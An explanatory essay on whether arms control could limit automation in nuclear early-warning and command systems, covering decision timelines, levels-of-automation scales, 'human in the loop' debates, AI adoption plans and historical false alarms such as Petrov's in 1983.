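# Arms control for automation in nuclear early-warning and command systems

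## How nuclear warning and command systems work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and order the use of its weapons. Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s, and some of the nine nuclear-armed states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missiles and warheads. It might also limit how much of the work of warning and command a state automates. Whether such limits are possible depends on what that work involves and how fast people have to do it.

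The American system is the best known, because the US government publishes the most about its own. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, divides the system into early-warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts, which together have more than 250 components. The Pentagon assigns the system five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces (which includes stopping an attack as well as starting one) and keeping the forces trained and ready. The whole system must meet a requirement that officials call "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never go off without that order. These two demands conflict, since an extra check before launch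 guards against error but also gives an enemy another point at which to disrupt the chain of command.

### One suspected attack, step by step

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces a large Russian first strike on the United States from the early indications to the launch crews.

Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, in orbits that match the Earth's rotation, first detect a missile by the heat of its exhaust during the boost phase, while its motors still burn. Cortino and Murphy put this detection within minutes of liftoff. After the motors cut out, large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain bounce radio waves off the object as it coasts, and computers use successive echoes to work out where it is heading. These radars cannot detect objects below the horizon, so they confirm a distant launch some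 minutes after the infrared alert.

Duty officers then judge whether the picture is real. Decoys, unusual atmospheric conditions, tampered data and broken sensors can all create the appearance of an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that technical failures have caused several false alarms.

If the officers cannot dismiss the warning, it moves up through a series of scripted conferences on secure lines. Participants assess the data in an early conference, hold a "missile attack conference" if the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in a final one. Together, the conferences connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear deterrence.

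Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. Planners prepared most of the options in it long before the crisis, though STRATCOM can also adapt a plan to the situation, for instance to make a limited strike. The president picks an option and proves his identity with codes on a card called the "biscuit". The codes don't check whether the warning was true or the choice was sensible.

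Staff at the command center, working with STRATCOM, turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once. Satellites and ordinary radio carry it to most of the force. Aircraft trailing very long wire antennas send it at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so submarines can receive it without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and no one can carry out a critical step alone. Unlike missiles, bombers can turn back after take-off.

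### The minutes available

Public figures are firmer for the two ends of this chain than for the steps between them. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched one. At the other end, American land-based missiles can reportedly leave their silos within about five minutes of a presidential decision. Subtracting that launch time from the warning time gives the time for everything in between. The table uses ten minutes for Hays's "only minutes", but this is an assumption, and a missile fired from very close could arrive sooner.

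| | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile fired close by |
|---|---|---|
| First infrared detection | Within minutes of liftoff | Within minutes of liftoff |
| Warning time | 15–30 minutes | About 10 minutes (assumed) |
| From the leader's decision to launch from silos | About 5 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Left for radar confirmation, assessment, conference and choice | 10–25 minutes | About 5 minutes |

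Suppose that radar confirmation and the officers' assessment together take four minutes, and that calling the conference and briefing the president takes another three. Both numbers are illustrative guesses. The president then has 3 to 18 minutes to choose in the intercontinental case. In the submarine case, time runs out two minutes before he can begin to weigh his options.

In practice, the time left to decide could be slightly longer, since the steps overlap and officers can start waking the president while the radars are still searching. It could also be shorter, because someone has to find him and get him to a secure line. New weapons shorten it further. Cortino and Murphy cite Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider that is harder to track because it manoeuvres on its way to the target.

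### Launch on warning

The calculations above matter only if the leader wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor evidence alone, before any explosion confirms the attack. Hays compares it with two slower options, waiting for the first detonations or absorbing the whole attack and retaliating with whatever forces survive.

States keep the option to launch quickly mainly because missiles in silos are vulnerable. A silo does not move, the enemy knows where it is, and an accurate warhead can destroy the missile inside. In a crisis, a state that could destroy its rival's land-based missiles in a surprise attack might be tempted to try. It would be less tempted if the rival may well launch those missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. Missiles on submarines at sea can survive a first strike, which reduces the need to launch quickly. How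 much they reduce it depends on how well the submarines can hide and whether an order could still reach them after the command posts were destroyed.

The United States has never fully settled in public when it would respond to a nuclear attack. In 1981 President Reagan directed that the country should not rely on an irrevocable launch on warning of a Soviet attack, but should be ready to launch its bombers, which it could call back. In 1997 an official repeated that the United States had the technical ability to launch on warning but did not rely on it. Hays finds elements of all three choices in the operational plans and describes the ambiguity as deliberate, because an attacker who cannot tell when the United States will respond cannot plan around the response.

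Russia also has a launch-on-warning posture, and China seems to be moving towards one. The Pentagon's 2024 and 2025 annual reports on Chinese military power describe such a shift, though these are an adversary's assessments. Chinese strategists have disagreed about whether the posture is wise. Outside analysts attribute the shift to American missile defences and long-range precision weapons, which together could leave China with too few surviving missiles to retaliate.

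Much of the pressure to automate comes from the option to launch on warning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that launch on warning may leave leaders minutes to decide, while other situations could allow days or weeks. A state prepared to absorb an attack before retaliating has far less to gain from saving ninety seconds through automation.

### Why two kinds of sensor

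Because a launch on warning is based only on sensor data, the American system requires two different kinds of sensor to report the attack. This is called "dual phenomenology", meaning that the sensors detect two separate physical effects. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect reflected radio waves. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds might fool an infrared satellite, but it would not produce a radar echo.

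Checking satellite warnings against radar makes false alarms much rarer, provided the two systems' errors are independent. For example, if each produced a convincing false attack on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would err on the same day about once in a million days, or once in some 2,700 years. But if both streams of data run through one computer and it fails, the two sensors will agree with each other and both be wrong. Software that merges the streams before a person sees them therefore needs watching, whether or not it contains any AI, because it can remove the independence that makes a second sensor useful.

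The requirement delays warning, since the radar report comes second, and it depends on radars that face the right way. Hays describes a gap to the south, because the United States has shut down its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. A missile from that direction might show up on the satellites with little to confirm it. The infrared satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and their signal alone might be enough to wake the president. The military is now adding larger numbers of satellites that have not passed it, and Hays points out that planners have not settled how much weight the new satellites' data should carry.

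### Fixed rules and learned ones

In the 1950s the US Air Force used the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, to link its warning radars to the centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Today machines pick signals out of the background noise, join successive readings into a track, calculate where the track leads and pass on the result. They also encrypt and relay orders, but people do most of the work between the warning and the order. Agahi calls the current US warning systems "semi-automated" because they detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the data. The Soviet Union took automation further with Perimeter, a system for transmitting launch orders after the leadership's death.

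Most of this older automation follows fixed rules. A simplified rule might raise an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level, lasts longer than a set number of seconds and moves as a rocket would. An engineer wrote each condition, and another engineer can read it, test values on either side of the threshold and find out exactly why the alarm sounded. The same input always gives the same output. But the rule covers only what its author thought of, so an unusual reflection that meets all three conditions will set off the alarm.

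In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples and label them "missile" or "not a missile", and a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can read it either, because it consists of those numbers. The method can find patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify. Agahi describes software of this type that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce the number of false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. She also describes using machine learning to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and to spot odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

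A learned rule depends on the quality of its examples, and there are no real examples of a mass nuclear missile attack because no country has ever launched one. Test firings and space launches supply plenty of data on single rockets, but a program trained to recognise a mass attack must learn from simulations, which contain what their designers expected to see. Its accuracy on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy during an attack. Retraining can also change the program's behaviour in places that no one meant to touch. This is hard to reconcile with a certification process that, as Hays describes it, must show that a system will perform exactly as intended even under attack.

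Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a kind of machine learning that takes in almost any text and produces more text, whereas a track classifier turns a few measurements into a score. They learn from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow which. A language model could summarise intelligence reports for the duty officers or draft a comparison of options for the president. Its errors are harder to catch than a classifier's because its false statements are as fluent as its true ones, and there may be no threshold or sensor reading to check them against.

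Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, judged even the advanced language models of 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now be less brittle. His objection to their opacity still holds, because better performance does not make a model easier to interpret.

### AI in the American, Russian and Chinese systems

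American officials have said openly that they want AI in this work, but have given little detail about where. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In his written statement, which Hays quotes at length, he also mentioned opportunities for adopting the technology "into the nuclear systems architecture" and promised to keep a human in the loop. Salem reports in *STRATCOM*, a trade-press report of August 2026, that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI among the tasks under way, without detail on whether or how the two are connected.

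Agahi reports that by September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Outside warning and command, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for its land-based missiles' maintenance data, which is now spread across 60 unconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.

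Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, unless Shanahan meant "directly" narrowly. Northrop Grumman's track-sorting software would also count as direct use if the Space Force adopted it for early warning, which is part of NC3. It is not clear from Agahi's account whether it has.

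Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written together on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in the cybersecurity of NC3. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic the same month, drew a darker conclusion from government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks. Its concern is "left of launch" operations, in which AI helps to predict that an enemy is about to fire and to pick out what to disable first. Both readings could be right, because AI can be a low priority in the nuclear commands and still reach them through the conventional forces, where it is spreading quickly.

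Much less public information is available about Russia's and China's systems. In November 2024, China joined the United States in a statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the statement does not describe any system. Russia and China also submitted views to a United Nations report on autonomous weapons in 2024. Neither country has an obvious equivalent to Cotton's testimony, and most of what is available in English is inference. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discussed where AI is "starting to creep into" command and warning systems, and why Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command. They know the subject well, but their argument is about Russia's incentives and does not prove what Russia has built.

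Even for the United States, outsiders can confirm very little. Hays notes that the rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified. A contract shows that the government is paying for software, but not that a duty officer relies on it. It is also hard to tell where the system ends. Shanahan counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the Air Force alone, and many more conventional sensors and networks that feed into them or could. A language model might summarise an intelligence report, an analyst might draw on the summary, and the analyst's conclusion might reach the president's conference with no mention of the model. Shanahan worries that the people in that conference may not know that AI has shaped what they see.

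## What a degree of automation is

A language model that summarises an intelligence report does part of the work that may inform a president's decision, even though it doesn't pick targets or send orders. Any agreement to limit automation would need a way to describe such a case, and the words "automated" and "manual" are too coarse. Engineers have had finer measures since the 1970s, though they devised them for robots and cockpits rather than treaties.

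For arms control, the degree of automation can be defined simply as how much of a given function a machine performs without human action, whether or not a human ever performed it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, instead defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. This definition suits an autopilot but suits an infrared satellite less well, because no human ever watched for missile exhaust from orbit. It also doesn't allow for degrees.

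### One scale with ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised the best-known measure. They were studying undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance, in particular the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms, and one thing they looked at was how much of the job to hand to a computer. Later writers mostly use a condensed version of their ten levels:

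| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
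| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The important break is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens unless a human acts, but from level 6 the computer goes ahead unless a human stops it. If the leader's phone line fails just after the system recommends a launch, a level 6 system will launch the missiles and a level 5 system won't.

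Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the human finds out afterwards. That matters a lot for a robot arm on the seabed, because the operator can often undo what the arm did. It matters very little for a missile, which no one can recall, and somewhat more for a bomber.

When applied to nuclear command, the scale leaves out how people come to believe that an attack is under way, because it starts when there are already options to consider. It also does not separate choosing an action from carrying it out. A system in which a human picks every target and machines do everything else has no obvious place on the scale.

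### Four functions, rated separately

Sheridan later helped to fix this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits the work into four functions and gives each its own range, from fully manual to fully automatic. The first is acquiring information, which means sensing and registering data, and includes pointing a radar and filtering what it picks up. The second is analysing information, which means drawing inferences from the data, such as predicting a tracked object's path. The third is choosing among possible responses, and the fourth is carrying out the choice. A single system can be highly automated in one function and largely manual in another.

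They wrote for designers who had to decide which functions to automate and how far. They thought this choice needed care because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A warning officer who used to plot tracks and now watches a screen for the software's mistakes has a different job, which he may do less well.

The four functions fit NC3 closely because its work already runs in that order. The examples below do not describe any one country's system.

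| Function | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Officers choose where each radar looks and watch its raw returns | Software runs the search and highlights suspicious returns, but the rest stay on the screen | Software directs the sensors and shows officers only the returns it classes as missiles |
| Analysing information | Officers plot the echoes and estimate by hand where an object will land | A computer projects each sensor's tracks, and officers compare the sensors | A model merges all the sensors' data into one verdict, such as "attack, 95% likely" |
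| Selecting a decision | Officers draft the options and the leader picks one | Software ranks several options and the leader picks one | Software picks an option, which stands unless someone vetoes it in time |
| Carrying it out | Staff encode the order by hand, and crews check it and turn keys | Software encodes and sends the order once staff release it, and crews turn keys | The leader's order goes straight to the missiles, which launch without a crew |

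In the first row, moving from middle to high automation removes the other returns from the screen, so an officer can no longer notice what the software missed. In the second row, it removes the comparison between satellites and radars, which is the reason for having two kinds of sensor.

Specialists disagree about how useful such ratings are. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, doubt that such models predict how well people will perform or help designers much. In an exchange with Kaber, another specialist, they agreed that real operators in complex systems may not behave as the models predict. This is a more serious problem for designers than for the parties to a treaty, who would use the ratings only to describe which tasks are done by people and which by machines. Still, a cap on automation would not guarantee that people would do their remaining tasks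 well.

### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

Automation, autonomy and AI are different things, though writing about nuclear weapons often uses the terms interchangeably. Automation is about whether a human or a machine performs a function. Autonomy is about how long, and in how wide a range of conditions, a machine operates without a human directing it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) separates "supervised autonomy", where a system performs tasks while humans watch, from "full autonomy", where it performs them unwatched for a period. AI is a family of techniques for building such machines.

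The definition of AI is less settled. Horowitz and his co-authors count even fixed, hand-written rules as "first wave" AI, while others use the term only for machine learning. A ban on AI in warning systems would outlaw much old, familiar software under the wider definition, but the narrower one would permit some of the most dangerous machines anyone could build, as long as they worked without machine learning.

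A box containing a timer and a transmitter could be set to send the launch order if headquarters sends no signal for thirty minutes. An engineer could have built it from 1960s relays, and hardly anyone would call it AI, yet it is fully automatic in both selecting the decision and carrying it out. By contrast, if planning staff ask the most capable language model on the market about the range of Russian missiles and check its answers against their files, they are using it only as a reference book.

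A limit on AI would catch the language model and miss the box. A limit on automation would do the reverse.

People who work on the subject do not always distinguish the two. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that a US commission on AI had recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He complained that people misstate this as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning. Of the four functions, he would let AI acquire and analyse information but restrict its use in selecting a decision. But the recommendation as he words it limits only AI, so it would not cover the box with the timer.

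*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has the opposite mismatch. It argues that the urgent problem is no longer autonomy as such, which militaries have long used in bounded systems, but modern machine learning in a much wider range of settings. Yet it proposes a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, which is a limit on automation.

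One worry about automation is that no human will decide. A separate worry is that nobody can predict what the machine will do in conditions outside its training. A rule about who decides does not address the second problem. Addressing it would require rules on testing, or on which techniques a state may use for which function.

Even a ban on automation "in NC3" would need to define NC3. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. American usage covers everything from situational awareness to force management. The same ban could therefore cover much more in the United States than in China.

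### In, on and out of the loop

Diplomats and officers more often describe automation by where the human stands in the "loop" of sensing, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed past a given step unless a human acts. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless a human intervenes to stop it. With humans out of the loop, it proceeds and no one can stop it. These arrangements correspond roughly to levels 1 to 5, level 6, and levels 7 to 10 of the ten-level scale, respectively.

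The definition refers to "a given step" because the degree of automation can differ from one step to another. A state could require a human act before any launch order goes out but none before its computers report that an attack is under way. The description "human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the name of the step.

Whether a human is on the loop or out of it can depend on how much time he has to act. If the software gives an officer sixty seconds to veto a launch but he needs ninety to understand what he is looking at, he is effectively out of the loop, even if the system is described as keeping him on it. An officer in the loop has a safer default under the same time pressure because no launch happens unless he approves it, though he can still approve one without understanding the situation.

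Definitions of "in the loop" vary. *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a conference paper on how people and automated systems cooperate, reserves the term for humans who are actively engaged, control the system directly and make decisions in real time. Humans "on the loop" supervise the system by setting goals and parameters. By that standard, an official who approves a finished recommendation is arguably not in the loop, though he clearly is under a looser definition. Su and colleagues find that states don't share a definition either. One government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, while another may accept a human on the loop.

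### Two states with a human in the loop

Suppose that State A and State B both truthfully declare that they keep a human in the loop. Neither can launch a missile without its leader's approval.

In State A, computers project the satellites' tracks and the radars' tracks separately, and officers compare the two. The officers then draft the options without software. Once the leader has chosen one, machines carry the order all the way to the missiles, with no crew to act on it. Staff see the order's progress only if they ask.

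State B has the same sensors. A model merges their data into one assessment and presents one recommended response for the leader to approve or reject. Staff then encode the order by hand, and crews turn keys.

The table rates both on the four functions. The ten levels apply fairly directly to selecting a decision. For the other three functions, 1 means wholly manual and 10 means wholly automatic.

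| Function | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 5 | 5 |
| Analysing information | 4 | 8 |
| Selecting a decision | 1 | 4 |
| Carrying it out | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Any of these ratings could be disputed, and the averages match by design. The two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order, so the highest and lowest ratings also match, and any single figure calculated from the numbers without regard to their order will be the same for both states.

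If the satellites report five missiles but the radars, which should have detected them by then, show nothing, State A's officers can tell the leader that the readings disagree and that they have good reason to suspect the satellites. In State B, the model combines the conflicting readings into one estimate before any human sees them. If its training gave the satellites a heavy weight, the leader sees "attack, 80% likely" above a single recommendation. He can still refuse, but he has no way of knowing that the radars show nothing, which is the best reason to refuse.

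State A also has a weakness, at the other end of the chain. If the leader orders a launch by mistake, or an impostor sends the order, there is no crew to stop it from reaching the missiles. An inspector who knew only each country's overall level of automation could not tell that State A needs people in its launch procedure while State B needs them in its analysis, so any cap would have to apply to each function separately.

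Writers still often describe automation with a single spectrum. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) places military AI on a spectrum of increasing autonomy, with analytic tools that aggregate data and detect patterns at the bottom. The part of State B's model that merges the sensor data would sit there, although it does more than anything else in either country to determine what the leader believes.

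### Hard cases

Horowitz and colleagues list rapid retargeting, which means quickly assigning missiles to new targets, among the command functions that are already automated. Its rating depends on who picks the targets. If an officer names the new target and a computer works out the flight data, the machine is only carrying out a decision. If software detects that a silo is out of action and passes its targets to other missiles, following priorities that planners set earlier, the software is doing some of the selecting. Pranay Vaddi, McGuire's fellow guest on ChinaTalk, described a further possibility, in which AI advises that some targets matter less to the president's objective or that other strikes have already destroyed them. If the missiles switched targets on that advice without anyone's approval, the software would be choosing what to destroy.

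Vaddi also asked how much one approval covers. A president might approve "option 1A", an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region might then find and strike the launchers with no further approval. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system can do this and that he was thinking about thirty years ahead. In his example, a human would have chosen the option but may have chosen none of the targets, so the degree of automation depends on which of the two is counted. McGuire answered that the first decision to use nuclear weapons must be human and that some delegation is inevitable after that, though for the foreseeable future he would probably accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

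A definition of "selecting a decision" therefore has to specify what counts as one decision. Counting each target as a separate decision would be stricter, but hard to apply to a large attack even without AI, because leaders already choose whole packages of targets that planners have prepared.

A language model that writes the leader's briefing can do more than anyone intended. It seems only to analyse information, at a middling level of automation, and to select nothing. But a briefing is short, so the model has to leave things out. If it omits a line about a radar that was down for maintenance, it has filtered the information that reaches the leader. If it describes only three of the five available responses, it has narrowed the options to a few, which is level 3 on the ten-level scale.

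How much this matters depends on the people around the model and the time they have. The draft is a convenience if there is an hour to spare and the staff have read the underlying reports, but it is most of what the leader knows if there are three minutes and nobody in the conference has seen the sources. An agreement therefore has to rate the software together with the people and the time available, since the same software deserves a low rating in the first setting and a high one in the second. Another reason for care is that, according to Su and colleagues, researchers doubt that language models give sound support under extreme pressure.

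Existing commitments may or may not cover the briefing. The American commitment of 2022, which Vaddi quoted, applies to actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, and a briefing surely informs them. Vaddi described the later joint statement with China as much simpler and less expansive.

In the third case, which involves no machine, a leader authorizes officers in advance to order a launch if an attack kills the leadership or cuts it off. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, wondered how far down such authority should go, whether to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. Either way, a human makes the choice, so the rating for selecting a decision stays at level 1 and a limit on automation would not restrict the arrangement.

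Yet delegation, like an automatic system such as Perimeter, keeps retaliation possible after the leader is gone. The difference is the officer's discretion, which lets him refuse to fire if he notices that something is odd. An officer under strict orders to fire whenever three conditions hold, who faces a court martial if he hesitates, comes close to acting as an automatic system would. An agreement that limited only machines might push a state towards giving such orders, and its drafters would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

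### The dispute over "human in the loop"

Specialists disagree about whether to keep the phrase "human in the loop," which is short and which governments are willing to use. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, has described American defence policy as keeping a human in the loop for lethal and other high-stakes decisions. But the official it quoted, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." That is a looser standard, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own target hours after he launched it.

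*Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (Horowitz, 2025) disputes the idea that US policy requires a human in the loop. The wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons supports him. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise judgment in deploying a weapon without approving each shot. This criticism concerns the policy for weapons in general and does not carry over directly to nuclear weapons, where the 2022 commitment does use the phrase "in the loop".

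Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, because placing a person in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk and can cause accidents by adding to the load on people already under stress. Horowitz was associate director of Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre, in 2019.

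Horowitz and his co-authors had already illustrated the first half of that argument in 2019 with a well-known case. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews were in the loop, with the final say on firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

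The second half, about overload, seems weaker for nuclear use. Relieving people of work makes sense for a pilot or an air-defence crew with many small decisions to make in an hour, and perhaps for the duty officers who sort incoming data. A leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war faces one decision, so workload is a poor reason to automate it.

The critics object for different reasons. Perry World House's argument points towards leaving more to machines. Su and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Rautenbach with the opposite complaint in its title, that keeping humans in the loop "is not enough" to make AI safe for nuclear weapons. They themselves object that governments use the term without agreeing on what it means or which actions humans must keep.

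Despite these objections, the phrase has a modest use. It fixes the default at one step. When that step is the launch decision, a dead phone line or a hesitant officer means no launch, and a state that honoured the phrase could not deploy the box with the timer. But State B also honours it, even though its leader approves a single recommendation and never learns that his radars detected nothing.

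## Why human deliberation matters: false alarms and trust in machines

Human deliberation means judgement by a person who has enough time, independent information and the freedom to refuse. Approval alone, which is what State B's leader gives, does not meet this definition.

Advocates of limiting automation to protect human deliberation argue that warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening, and that people have caught these errors in the past by using context the machines lacked. They expect more automation to leave people less time to do this and to weaken their habit of checking, so they want some functions to stay with people who have time and independent information. The historical evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

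### False alarms from 1960 to 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. According to Air Defense Command's official history of the radar network, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where missiles would land followed it. Another official history, published by the National Security Archive, also mentions the missing impact points. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives a more frightening account, in which the radar's signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

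Each repair removed only a known cause of false alarms. After engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, electrical interference, partly from vehicles near the antennas, caused more false alarms. Once they had dealt with that, satellites and debris in orbit did the same.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss because it looked like the attack that planners expected. A test scenario had got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the event to President Carter in a memo, which Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded with a cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's operators could not tell at once that the attack was false. But some data also went straight from the sensors to the Pentagon's command center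 and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's staff soon saw them too, since the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none of the missiles on the screen. A conference of senior officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

Accounts of that night differ. The National Security Archive's summary of other documents says that eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and could question the commanders, but he also had reason to defend the system.

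*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, traced the false alarm of 3 June 1980 to a single faulty chip. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

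Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the displays at SAC and the Pentagon showed different attacks. NORAD's staff had no display of what their computer was sending out. Three days later they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

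The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is less well documented, and most accounts rely on what the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, said years later. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had not been certain. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

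Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles is the best example of a person using context that the machine lacked. In the American cases, the officers mostly compared one machine's output with another's. A program could have done the same. In 1960, for instance, it could have withheld the highest alarm until the computer had predicted an impact. The American cases are therefore good evidence for showing people separate streams of data, but weaker evidence that people have judgement no machine could match.

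### Reliability or luck

Brown found the events of 1979 reassuring. He told Carter that the system's design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". After the alarms of June 1980, he warned Carter that the automated parts might mislead again, but he saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data, as Time reported when the memo became public.

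Hart and Goldwater's counts support his case. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. One of the four involved real missiles, fired in a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980, and a track whose possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House note published by the National Security Archive, the officers ended the conference after five minutes, once they knew that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

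Critics think the outcome owed more to circumstances. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) sets out the objections of Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. Sagan argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. He also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoided learning about deeper design faults. Blair pointed out that in the late 1970s war plans had begun to include launching under attack, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Petrov's alarm did come at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

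The best-known anecdote from these years supports the critics. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, recounted that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Brzezinski had believed the false warning until he received this independent information. The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball places it in June 1980.

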